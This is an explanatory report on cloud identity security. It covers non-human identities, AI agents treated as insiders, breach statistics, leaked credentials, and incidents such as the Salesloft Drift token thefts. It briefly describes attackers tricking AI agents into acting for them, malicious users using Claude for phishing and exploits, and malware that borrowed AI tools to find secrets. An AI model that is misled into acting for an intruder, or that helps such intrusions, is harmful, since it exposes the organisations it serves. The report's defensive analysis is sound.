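# Non-human identities and AI agents as insiders: why cloud threat models now centre on blast radius

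## Accounts, credentials and permissions in a cloud

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. A company that moves to a cloud has an account with the provider, and its staff and programs send requests to create, read, change and delete whatever is in that account. Far more programs than staff send these requests. Each program has its own valid access, so an attacker who steals that access or misleads the program can do damage without breaking in. A configuration mistake can do damage without an attacker. Security specialists define the blast radius of an account or program as everything that someone could read, change or destroy by misusing it. They now ask how large each blast radius is, as well as how to keep strangers out.

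### One request, from credential to log entry

A retailer might have a small program that reads a file of the day's invoices from cloud storage every night and adds them up. On AWS, the largest cloud provider, the file would sit in the storage service Amazon S3 and the program would run on a rented virtual machine. To read the file, the program must present a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate.

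A developer can supply the credential in two ways. The older way is to create a user in the account, generate an access key for it and save that key in the program's settings. An access key is an identifier and a secret that work until someone revokes them. The other way is to attach a role to the virtual machine. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily, and AWS issues fresh credentials each time. Customers can set these to last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS no longer recognises them. AWS notes that temporary credentials carry the same permissions as long-lived ones until they expire, though a session token must accompany every request. Expiry therefore limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but not what the thief can do in that time.

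Under AWS's signing protocol, the program never sends the secret itself. It puts the request into a standard form, derives from the secret a signing key that works for one service in one region on one day, and uses that key to compute a short code from the request. AWS repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match shows that the sender holds the secret and that nobody altered the request on the way. Many other systems rely on bearer tokens, strings that travel with the request and work for anyone who copies them. Signing is safer against eavesdroppers, but it proves only that the sender has the secret, so a thief who finds the secret in a settings file can sign requests just as the retailer's program does.

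The next steps are authentication and authorisation, which AWS handles through its Identity and Access Management (IAM) service and describes in *How IAM works*. In authentication, IAM matches the credential to a principal, meaning any person or program that a cloud can authenticate and grant permissions to. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is "thus the unit of accountability". The principal for the nightly job is the role, not the developer who wrote the program.

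In authorisation, IAM decides whether the principal may do what it has requested. It gathers the details of the request, including the principal, the operation (reading a file is "GetObject"), the file, and circumstances such as the internet address, the time and whether the connection is encrypted. It then checks them against policies, which are documents where the retailer's administrators have listed what each principal may do. IAM denies requests by default, so a policy must explicitly allow each one. An explicit denial in any policy overrides every allowance, and certain kinds of policy limit what the others can allow. The main exception to the default denial is the account's root user, whose requests within the account generally succeed.

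The invoice program only needs permission to read the files in one folder, and an administrator can grant exactly that. An administrator in a hurry can instead put an asterisk in place of both the operation and the folder, which permits every storage operation on every file. The program runs equally well either way, so its normal operation doesn't reveal the excess permissions.

Finally, CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, records the operation, the time, the caller and the address the request came from. For a role, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the entry holds the role's name, a session name and when AWS issued the temporary credentials. It does not include a person's name unless an administrator has required callers to declare a "source identity", which CloudTrail continues to record even when one role takes on another.

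Reading a file counts as a "data event". According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail does not log data events by default and charges extra for them, and the customer has to switch on this logging for each type of resource. A company can therefore have a good record of who created and deleted its storage folders but no record of who read the files inside.

### Why identity is the main gate

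With the right permissions, a principal can use the same procedure to start a thousand machines, add a user to the administrators' group or delete an entire store of data. These requests go to addresses that anyone on the internet can reach, because customers need to manage their accounts from anywhere. In a company's own machine room, an intruder would usually have to get past a locked door or a firewall to reach the administrative controls. A cloud account relies mostly on the credential and its permissions to keep intruders out. IAM also evaluates the address a request comes from, so a customer can add a network condition, such as a policy that rejects requests from outside the office, but this restriction is not there by default.

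### The kinds of non-human identity

A non-human identity is a principal that is software. The most familiar kind is the service account, which belongs to an application rather than a person. Several programs may share one. Administrators seldom change the password because every program that uses the account would have to switch to the new one at the same moment. Copies of the password often sit in plain text files on several servers.

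A workload is a particular running process or container (a packaged program with everything it needs to run). *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes it from the configuration that launched it, since one configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. Newer systems check properties of each process and then issue it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the certificate proves a connection comes from a trusted container but doesn't guarantee what that container will do next.

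Build pipelines (CI/CD) automatically test new code and deploy it to production. Because they must be able to change live systems, they have some of the widest permissions in a company. Many pipelines run on another firm's service and once needed a stored cloud key there. Federated trust removes that need because the cloud accepts the other system's signed statement of identity instead of a key, usually through a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). Third-party integrations, such as a supplier's monitoring tool, raise a related difficulty because the customer grants the access while the supplier looks after the credential. CloudTrail now has a field for the supplier's account number when a supplier acts through temporary delegated access.

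AI agents are the newest kind of non-human identity. An agent is a language model with tools and credentials that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task. Someone could, in principle, read an ordinary service account's code before it runs, but an agent may act differently on identical input, so confirming which agent is calling does little to predict what it will request. Companies often do not even confirm which agent is calling. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and others lend them a human's credentials. In those cases a log can show only the key or the employee. There are still competing proposals for delegation, which means giving an agent limited authority to act on someone's behalf.

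Long-lived keys persist among all these kinds. CloudTweaks' *Legacy IAM was built for humans* (2025) attributes this to slow access systems, security reviews that fit agents badly and pressure to ship, which make a fixed key the easiest option.

### How many there are

Published ratios of machine to human identities range from about 45 to one up to 40,000 to one, and the spread reflects differences in counting more than differences between companies. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape*, a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity leaders, puts the ratio at 109 to one. Respondents expected machine identities to grow by 77% over the next twelve months and human ones by 56%, according to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*. "Human identities" presumably means people's accounts rather than people, since few employers plan to hire at that pace. If both forecasts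 came true, the ratio would rise only to about 124 to one.

The figure of 500 comes from a survey by the software company ManageEngine. The survey covered 515 identity and security leaders in the United States and Canada, according to Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*. CIO Influence reports that it found ratios that commonly exceed 100 to one and approach 500 to one in some sectors. ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* credits the same figures to the security firm Obsidian Security, along with an identical finding that 12% of organisations have fully automated the management of machine identities. Two surveys are unlikely to agree on all three figures, so these reports should probably count as one piece of evidence.

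Other figures come from counting accounts instead of asking managers. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found a ratio of 144 to one. Quinn's *Machine Identities Now Outnumber Humans 40,000 to 1* (2025) reports a much higher ratio from the cloud security company Sysdig. Yet the same article gives the average organisation 915 users and 41,605 service accounts, which is about 45 to one. The 40,000 figure is close to the number of service accounts, so it may be a count mistakenly presented as a ratio, or it may rest on a much wider definition of a machine identity.

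Different definitions explain much of the remaining variation. Some counts include every key and certificate while others include only accounts, and a firm that runs its software in short-lived containers will report more of everything. Survey answers are also estimates by people who may not know. In ManageEngine's survey, 80% of top leaders believed that their organisation tracked dormant or ownerless machine accounts, but barely half of the practitioners agreed. Palo Alto Networks, ManageEngine and Sysdig all sell products for the problem they measure. It is safe to say that software identities outnumber human ones by tens or low hundreds to one in large organisations. The ratio is a poor guide to risk, though, because a thousand containers that can each read one folder are less dangerous than a single pipeline with administrator rights.

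### Threat models, perimeters and zero trust

A threat model describes what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, what access those attackers start with and which parts of the system the owner assumes are trustworthy. The older model for company networks was a guarded perimeter, in which attackers start outside, a firewall keeps them out and everything inside is trusted. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare this model to an airport in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Passengers pass through one checkpoint and can then move around the boarding area, where everyone is assumed to have been screened. Similarly, an attacker who gets past the firewall can move freely from system to system. Cloud services and remote work added a second problem, since a company with staff at home and data at several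 providers has no single perimeter to guard.

The alternative is zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester, building on earlier work in the US Defense Department and a group called the Jericho Forum. The main change to the threat model is that the defender assumes an attacker is already on the network, and so trusts a request from inside the building no more than one from a café. The owner moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource and grants access to each one separately, for one session at a time and with the fewest privileges the task needs. The owner also considers the device's state and any unusual behaviour.

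A cloud's permission check already works somewhat like this, as the invoice program's request shows. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a human resources employee's credentials and company laptop may still be able to open the employee database, because that account is meant to have access. Zero trust limits the intruder to what the account can reach, which is little protection if the account can reach everything.

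NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) anticipated problems with automated administrators. A software agent may face a lower bar for authentication than a person does, such as a simple key where a person would need a second proof of identity. An attacker could steal that key and impersonate the agent, or trick the agent into acting on the attacker's behalf.

### Who counts as an insider

In the classic definition, an insider is a person. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies the word to anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) adopted nearly the same wording in 2023. Insiders need not be malicious. CISA's types include employees who ignore the rules, employees who send a document to the wrong address, saboteurs, employees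 recruited by criminals, and contractors. An employee who lets someone else in by clicking a fraudulent link counts as an accidental insider.

Whether software can be an insider depends on which official definition one uses. NIST's online glossary defines an insider as "any person with authorized access", but also as an "entity inside the security perimeter" that uses its authorised access in a way the grantor did not approve. A service account fits the second definition. A sponsored post from the company QA, published by the professional association ISACA, goes further. It describes AI agents and machine accounts as a new class of insider and calls the division between internal and external threats increasingly meaningless.

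A criminal abroad who uses a stolen service key is an outsider with an insider's access. Counting such cases as insider breaches makes insiders outnumber outsiders almost by definition, and breach statistics differ on this point. The term "pre-authorised insider" is more precise. It means a principal that already holds valid access and so can be misused without a break-in, whether the cause is a thief, a careless owner or the program's own error.

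For all of these the oldest remedy is least privilege, which means giving each principal only the permissions its job needs. Saltzer published a version of the idea in 1974, in an article on the security of Multics, an early multi-user computer system. He and Schroeder revised it for their 1975 paper, where they wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, but they noted that it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They considered insiders too, warning that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

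Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and the same paper shows why this one is hard to apply. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a certain file, one must check whether his name is on the file's access list, whether he can change the list, whether he can change who may change it, and so on. The same chain of questions applies to cloud permissions, because a policy can grant the right to edit policies. A program that may not read the invoices, but may edit its own permissions, can grant itself access with one request and read them with the next.

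## How attackers get in, according to breach data

An attacker needs some access to an account before they can use its chains of permissions. Security companies often claim that attackers now get this access by signing in with valid credentials instead of exploiting software flaws. Breach data for 2025 support this claim for cloud accounts and online applications, but not for computer systems in general, where software flaws were the most common single way in.

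### Breaches of all kinds

The broadest dataset comes from the US telecommunications company Verizon, whose *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents that took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, supplied the data. Verizon's analysts examined more than 31,000 incidents and confirmed that an unauthorised party had obtained data in more than 22,000 of them.

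The analysis of how attackers got in covers about 20,000 breaches, excluding those that came from employees' errors or misuse of access. Attackers started by exploiting a vulnerability (a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent) in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. They started with credential abuse, such as signing in with a stolen password, in 13%, down from 22%.

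Part of that fall comes from a change in categories. Verizon now counts pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker deceives someone in a live exchange, for example by phoning a help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a password. It accounts for 6% of breaches, some of which would previously have counted as credential abuse. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have been 16%, still well below 22%.

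Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, disputes the idea that identity attacks are receding. He adds phishing, at 16%, to the adjusted 16% for credential abuse and gets 32%, a point more than vulnerabilities. He calls the identity picture "broadly stable", but the same sum for the previous year is 38%, against 20% for vulnerabilities, so by this method the lead of identity attacks shrank from 18 points to one. Some phishing messages also persuade people to install malicious software rather than asking for a password. Orlando works for Push Security, which sells protection against identity attacks. He is right, though, that Verizon's four named categories cover only 66% of the breaches.

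The sample also changed. Verizon added contributors and collected data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, and the number of breaches in the sample nearly doubled. A criminal group that exploits one flaw at hundreds of companies adds hundreds of breaches to the count, so a few such campaigns can shift the percentages. Verizon warns that its data is affected as contributors join and leave.

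The increase could still be real, because organisations have more exploited flaws to fix and are taking longer to fix them. Verizon found that the median organisation had to fix 16 vulnerabilities from CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws in 2025, up from 11, and that the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. Even quick patching may not be enough. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploitation began, on average, seven days before the software's maker released a patch.

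AI may be helping attackers get in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques for getting in that these users worked on with Claude, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Phishing accounted for the same share of breaches as the year before, so heavy use of AI for a technique does not necessarily make it succeed more often. Any effect on vulnerability exploitation may have come after Verizon's incident data ends in October 2025, as its analysts describe a growing impact from AI-assisted vulnerability research in early 2026.

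Mandiant, an investigation firm that Google owns, found almost the same share for exploits in its own cases. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Where investigators could identify the way in, it was an exploit 32% of the time. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, followed at 11%. Stolen credentials fell from 16% in 2024 to 9%. Exploits have been the most common way in for six years running in Mandiant's cases, ahead of stolen credentials.

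Mandiant counts a case as a cloud compromise when the intruder reaches the victim's cloud environment. Exploits were the way in for only 6% of these cases. Voice phishing accounted for 23%, compromised suppliers for 17%, stolen credentials for 16%, email phishing for 15% and malicious insiders for 14%.

### Two Google charts that seem to conflict

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, shows the same contrast in two charts. The first shows how attackers got into customers' systems on Google Cloud itself. Software flaws lead with 44.5%, followed by weak or absent credentials with 27.2% and misconfiguration with 21%. The second covers the cloud and software-as-a-service (SaaS) environments that Mandiant investigated or monitored. SaaS means online applications that the supplier runs for the customer, such as the customer database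 Salesforce. In these environments, identity issues account for 83% of cases and exploits for 2%.

The charts cover different victims. Those on Google Cloud had mostly rented machines and installed third-party software on them without keeping it up to date. Attackers scan the whole internet for such software, and many want only computing power. Google saw attackers installing cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines within about 48 hours of the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites.

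Mandiant's cases come from organisations that call in investigators or pay for monitoring, and they span several cloud providers. Intruders went after data in 73% of them. A company that keeps its customer records in Salesforce does not run the underlying software, so an attacker can't rely on the company having left it unpatched. It is easier to deceive an employee or steal a connected application's access.

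Google Cloud's chart also seems to be based on few cases. Google gives no case count and notes that the data reflect a subset of observed activity, but all six percentages match whole numbers out of 81: 36 incidents for the two kinds of software flaw together, 22 for credentials, 17 for misconfiguration, four for exposed interfaces and two for everything else. The figures for the first half of 2025, in an earlier edition of Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*, also match whole numbers out of 34. A larger sample could produce the same percentages, but it would then be a coincidence that they all fit such a small total.

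If those are the true totals, incidents involving software flaws rose from one to 36 between the two halves of the year. That jump is too large to be chance, though a couple of widely exploited flaws could explain much of it. Credential incidents would also have risen, from 16 to 22. Their share fell from 47.1% to 27.2%, but that would be because exploits surged, not because attackers used weak passwords less.

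Google suggests that its secure default settings and credential protections may have closed the easier routes and driven attackers towards software flaws. Google has an interest in that explanation, and a rise in the number of credential incidents would count against it. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), an unofficial post by someone who worked on the report's release, is more cautious. It tells readers tempted to blame AI for producing more unknown flaws that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct".

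### What counts as an identity attack

Differences in definition account for the rest of the contrast. In the chart of Google Cloud customers, the only category for identity is weak or absent credentials, such as an account with a guessable password or none at all. The 83% in Mandiant's cases combines five categories:

- phishing, 31% (17% by voice, 12% by email and 2% by other means)
- compromised suppliers, 21%
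- stolen credentials, 21%
- malicious insiders, 7%
- malicious code in software packages, 3%

Stolen credentials alone account for 21% of Mandiant's cases, close to the 27.2% for weak or absent credentials on Google Cloud. Different definitions therefore explain most of the gap in identity-related breaches, but not the gap between 44.5% and 2% for software flaws, which exists because the two datasets cover different victims.

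A similarly broad grouping also changes the order in the general datasets. In Mandiant's full 2025 caseload, phishing, suppliers, stolen credentials and insiders add up to 37%, against 32% for exploits. In Verizon's data, phishing, pretexting and credential abuse add up to 35%, against 31% for vulnerabilities. The table shows the narrow and broad counts side by side.

| Dataset | Period | Software flaws | Stolen, weak or abused credentials | Broad identity grouping |
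|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, breaches excluding errors and misuse | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | 31% | 13% | 35% |
| Mandiant, all investigations with a known way in | 2025 | 32% | 9% | 37% |
| Mandiant, cloud compromises | 2025 | 6% | 16% | 85% |
| Google Cloud, its own customers | Jul to Dec 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% | no broad grouping |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant's cloud and SaaS cases | Jul to Dec 2025 | 2% | 21% | 83% |

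The 85% and 83% figures both come from Mandiant's work and cover overlapping periods, so they are not independent evidence. Whether exploits or identity attacks rank first in the general datasets depends on the definition used, but identity attacks lead by a wide margin in Mandiant's cloud cases under either definition.

Missing evidence can inflate the identity category further. Sophos (2026), a security company, attributes 67% of the incidents its teams handled in 2025 to identity-related weaknesses and only 16% to exploited vulnerabilities. It describes a shift from exploits to compromised credentials, the opposite of what Verizon and Mandiant found. But Sophos acknowledges that "compromised credentials" is a catch-all. Its investigators often lack logs from some of the systems involved, and sometimes have no logs at all, so they can say only that the attacker had working credentials.

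Mandiant instead drops cases in which it could not identify how the attacker got in. Its stolen-credentials category still has some of the same weakness, because it typically includes intrusions where the earliest trace is a login with valid credentials. An unrecorded phishing call or exploit may have come before that login.

### How much of it involves software identities

The Verizon, Mandiant and Google breakdowns don't list non-human identities separately, but Google's 83% gives a rough upper limit on the share of cases in which the attacker could have entered with a program's credentials. Phishing and malicious insiders, which depend on deceiving or recruiting a person, make up 38% of all Mandiant's cloud and SaaS cases. Subtracting that from 83% leaves at most 45%.

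The true figure is probably well below 45%, because stolen credentials include people's passwords as well as programs' keys, and Google does not count them separately. Some of its examples do involve software credentials. One intruder entered a company's systems in late 2025 with AWS access keys that had probably leaked from a password manager in 2022. The supplier cases include the theft of access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an application connected to many companies' Salesforce accounts.

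Some attacks involve both human and non-human identities. A group that Google tracks as UNC6040 phoned employees, posing as the IT help desk, and persuaded them to authorise a data-extraction application for Salesforce. In breach statistics this is voice phishing, because the attackers deceived people, but they stole the data through an application with valid access.

The security company SpyCloud estimates from a survey that 31% of intrusions come through non-human identities. That is possible, since it is below the 45% limit, but it is weak evidence because it relies on respondents' estimates, as do the surveys that count machine identities, and because SpyCloud sells protection against stolen credentials. Sophos and Push Security also sell defences against the attacks they count. However, Sophos works from incidents its own staff handled, so its 67% is better evidence than a survey answer,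 even with the catch-all category.

These breakdowns do not list AI agents as a way in. Mandiant's analysts do not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. They did find QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that checked infected machines for AI tools and used them to search for configuration files. By then, the intruder had already got in through a malicious software package.

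Outsiders still cause far more breaches than insiders in the ordinary sense. Verizon attributes 88% of breaches to external actors and 12% to internal ones, down from 18% the year before. Many of the internal cases were mistakes. Verizon classifies a breach by who caused it, not by whose access they used, so a criminal with a stolen service key counts as external. Mandiant attributes 6% of the intrusions it investigated to malicious insiders, most of them North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false or stolen identities. In its cloud cases the insider share is 14%, still well below the combined share of phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers.

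### The first step and the steps after it

All the percentages so far describe how intrusions began, but attackers who enter through a software flaw often need valid credentials to go further. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the 13% that began with it. In about two-thirds of the breaches that involved credential abuse, the attacker had started some other way, such as with an exploit or a phishing email. When every stage of the intrusion is counted, credential abuse is more common than the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

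In one espionage campaign that Mandiant investigated, a group linked to China installed a hidden backdoor on network appliances, which often can't run intrusion-detection software. The group probably captured valid credentials passing through those devices. It used them to sign in to the system that manages the victim's virtual machines, where it copied some of the most sensitive ones, including those that store passwords and handle logins. Because the copies were never switched on, security software inside them couldn't raise an alarm. The intruders could extract more credentials from the copies and go on to read the mailboxes of developers and administrators.

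The first step recorded in breach data may not be the first one attackers took. Mandiant lists "prior compromise" as the way in for 10% of its cases in 2025, and for 30% of those involving ransomware. In these cases one group broke in and passed its access to another, so the category doesn't show how the first group got in. It may have used stolen credentials in some cases and exploits in others.

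Orlando goes further and treats stolen credentials as a cause of ransomware. He cites Verizon's finding that half of ransomware victims had credentials leaked or stolen in the 95 days before the attack. But leaks are common. He also reports that malware steals an average of 2,362 corporate credentials a month in the records Verizon studied. Without knowing how many similar companies had leaks but no ransomware, we cannot tell how much the leaks contributed.

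Once intruders are inside, permissions affect what they can do more than patches do. Verizon's analysts examined 176 techniques for gaining higher privileges or obtaining more credentials, taken from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Better management of privileges would help to block about 65% of them, and patches only about 10%. These figures count each technique once, however often attackers use it. Still, they suggest that a company that responds to the rise in exploits only by patching faster would do little to limit an intruder who gets in anyway.

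Companies are slow to correct excessive permissions. Verizon found that, in cloud environments run by third parties, it took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. It took about a month to fix half of the cases of missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Verizon says that anyone can recognise an administrator account, but cloud permissions are so finely divided that deciding which ones are excessive is almost impossible under normal time pressure. Its analysts advise paying particular attention to service and machine accounts because they expect AI agents to work through them.

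## How service credentials are stolen and reused

Attackers got in with stolen credentials in about a fifth of Mandiant's cloud and SaaS cases, and some of those credentials had leaked years before attackers used them. Service credentials are easy to create and copy but hard to revoke, so leaked ones often keep working.

### Where the copies go

A developer whose program needs an outside service usually generates a key on the provider's website and must store it where the program can read it. The safest place is a vault, a system that keeps credentials encrypted and releases them only to approved programs, but pasting the key into a settings file or the code itself is quicker. The key is then in every copy of that file, including those in the shared repository and its history, in container images and on colleagues' laptops. Programs can also write keys into their logs when they record a failed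 request. In 2016 attackers found an AWS access key in Uber's code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used it to reach private data on 57 million users.

In November 2025, a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 infected packages that developers install to build JavaScript software, and it collected credentials from each machine it reached. The stolen data gave a rare view of how far credentials spread. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analysed it for *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The data covered 6,943 machines and held 33,185 different credentials. At least 3,760 still worked, and each of those appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as editor settings and build output. Most of the machines (59%) were build servers, not personal computers.

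In 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded inside companies in 2025, the secret had leaked only in tools such as Slack or Jira, often because someone pasted it into a message during urgent troubleshooting. AI tools have added another source of leaked keys. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Setup guides for popular MCP tools tell users to put keys directly in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them worked.

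Some keys leak only when a website goes live. Developers often keep keys out of their code by referring to an environment variable, a named setting that the server supplies. Before publication, a build tool merges the site's scripts into one file for visitors' browsers. A badly configured tool replaces the variable's name with the key itself, so every visitor downloads the key. A scan of the source code would miss the leak because the source contains only the variable's name.

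In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched for exposed credentials in the pages of about 10 million websites as a browser would load them. They tested what they found against 14 providers and confirmed 1,748 working credentials, which had been public for an average of 12 months. One AWS credential belonged to a bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system.

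### How many secrets leak

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, up 34% on the year before. Commits rose faster, by 43%, so secrets per commit fell slightly, and the increase in leaks came from developers committing more code rather than becoming more careless.

The total also depends on how secrets are counted. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but a 34% rise to 28.65 million implies about 21.4 million for that year. The company had reprocessed its older data with a better filter for false positives, which seems to have removed a tenth of the earlier count. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that the original figure is a vendor's measurement rather than a census, and that detecting a secret doesn't establish that it was live. The same limits apply to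 the new figure.

Counts on the web vary for similar reasons. The security company Intruder scanned about 5 million web applications in December 2025 and found about 42,000 exposed tokens, according to *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026). Demir and colleagues found 1,748 on twice as many sites, but they looked for credentials from 14 providers, while Intruder searched for 334 types of secret. Demir and colleagues started with about 2 million strings that looked like credentials, and only 0.09% of them worked. Most of the rest were false matches for GitHub tokens. For AWS, whose keys have a more distinctive format, 19% worked.

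AI coding tools may have made leaks more frequent for a time. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret in 2025, against 1.5% of all commits. Its monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits in August and fall to 13, the human rate, by December. If the yearly and monthly figures measure the same thing, they conflict, because a yearly average cannot exceed the highest month. The December rate is probably a better guide to current tools than the yearly average.

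The best evidence that leaked credentials stay dangerous for years comes from a group that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026. At that pace, it would take more than seven years to halve the number that still work.

### Why possession is enough

Many of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who copies them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) does not require the sender to prove that they hold a cryptographic key. The server checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and permits the request, but not that the sender is the program the token was issued to. Signing each request, as AWS does, doesn't protect against a thief who has copied the signing secret.

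Multifactor authentication usually doesn't prevent the reuse of a stolen token, because it protects the login rather than the token. After a person enters a password and confirms the login on a phone, the service issues a token so that they needn't repeat this for every request. A thief with the token skips the login. Programs usually have no second factor, since nobody is there to approve a prompt when a job runs. An administrator may pass a multifactor check when connecting an outside application, but the application's token then works without one.

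A service can make stolen tokens less useful by tying them to something the thief lacks. One method is to accept a token only from known internet addresses. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an IETF standard, describes another, in which the service binds each token to a public key when issuing it and the program using the token must prove that it holds the matching private key. A stolen token is then useless on its own, but an intruder who also copies the private key can still use it.

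### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from the software company Salesloft to carry out hundreds of further intrusions. Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorise an application without giving it a password. The application receives an access token and often a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens. Drift held these tokens for every connected customer.

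The intruder, whom Google tracks as UNC6395, had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. In that time, they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. According to Mandiant's closing summary, the intruder also used Salesloft's GitHub tokens to search for secrets, and copied secrets held in environment variables. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or moved from there to AWS. The intruder could plausibly have used the stolen secrets to reach AWS, but Mandiant's summary doesn't confirm this.

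From 8 to 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the main aim was to collect more credentials. The intruder searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

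Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, published a timeline of its own case (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and spent several days studying how the data was organised and how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. Customers had pasted keys into some of their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

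Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and the thefts stopped. Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August, six days after the attackers exported its data. Salesloft first said that customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected, but on 28 August Google warned that any token stored in Drift might be compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. It could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

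Estimates of the number of victims differ widely. Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number" of customers, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that they were affected. Many victims never go public, so 22 is a minimum. Google's figure is more likely to be near the true number, though it includes organisations with unconfirmed losses. Cloudflare also wrote of hundreds of victims.

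### The exposure window

A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires or until the owner discovers the theft and revokes it. The exposure window is the shorter of the two periods:

exposure window = min(L, D + R)

L is the credential's remaining lifetime at the time of the theft, D is the time until the owner discovers the theft, and R is the time the owner then needs to revoke the credential.

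A key with no expiry has an unlimited L, so the window is D + R. Mandiant found that the median intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, and the median espionage case for 122 days. If the owner revokes the key on the day of discovery, those figures are rough estimates of the window. They are rough because Mandiant counts from when the intruder enters a system, and a key may leak long before that. The AWS keys in Google Cloud's password-manager case had probably been exposed for about three years when the intruder used them.

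A stolen one-hour token works for at most an hour, and for 30 minutes on average if theft is equally likely at any moment. Few owners would notice the theft in that time, so discovery hardly matters. This is a large improvement on 14 days, but Cloudflare's attacker needed only three minutes for the export itself. That attacker had spent days preparing, which would have been harder with a token that kept expiring. A short lifetime also protects less if the thief takes the refresh token too, because the thief can then get new access tokens until the refresh token expires.

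The formula also assumes that the thief steals a credential only once, but some attackers can keep requesting new ones. The best-known example is the 2019 theft from the US bank Capital One. A virtual machine on AWS gets its role's temporary credentials from the metadata service, at an internal address that only the machine itself can reach. According to the US criminal complaint, the attacker sent commands through a misconfigured firewall on one of the bank's machines and obtained the credentials of that machine's role. In effect, the firewall passed an outsider's request to the internal address and returned the answer.

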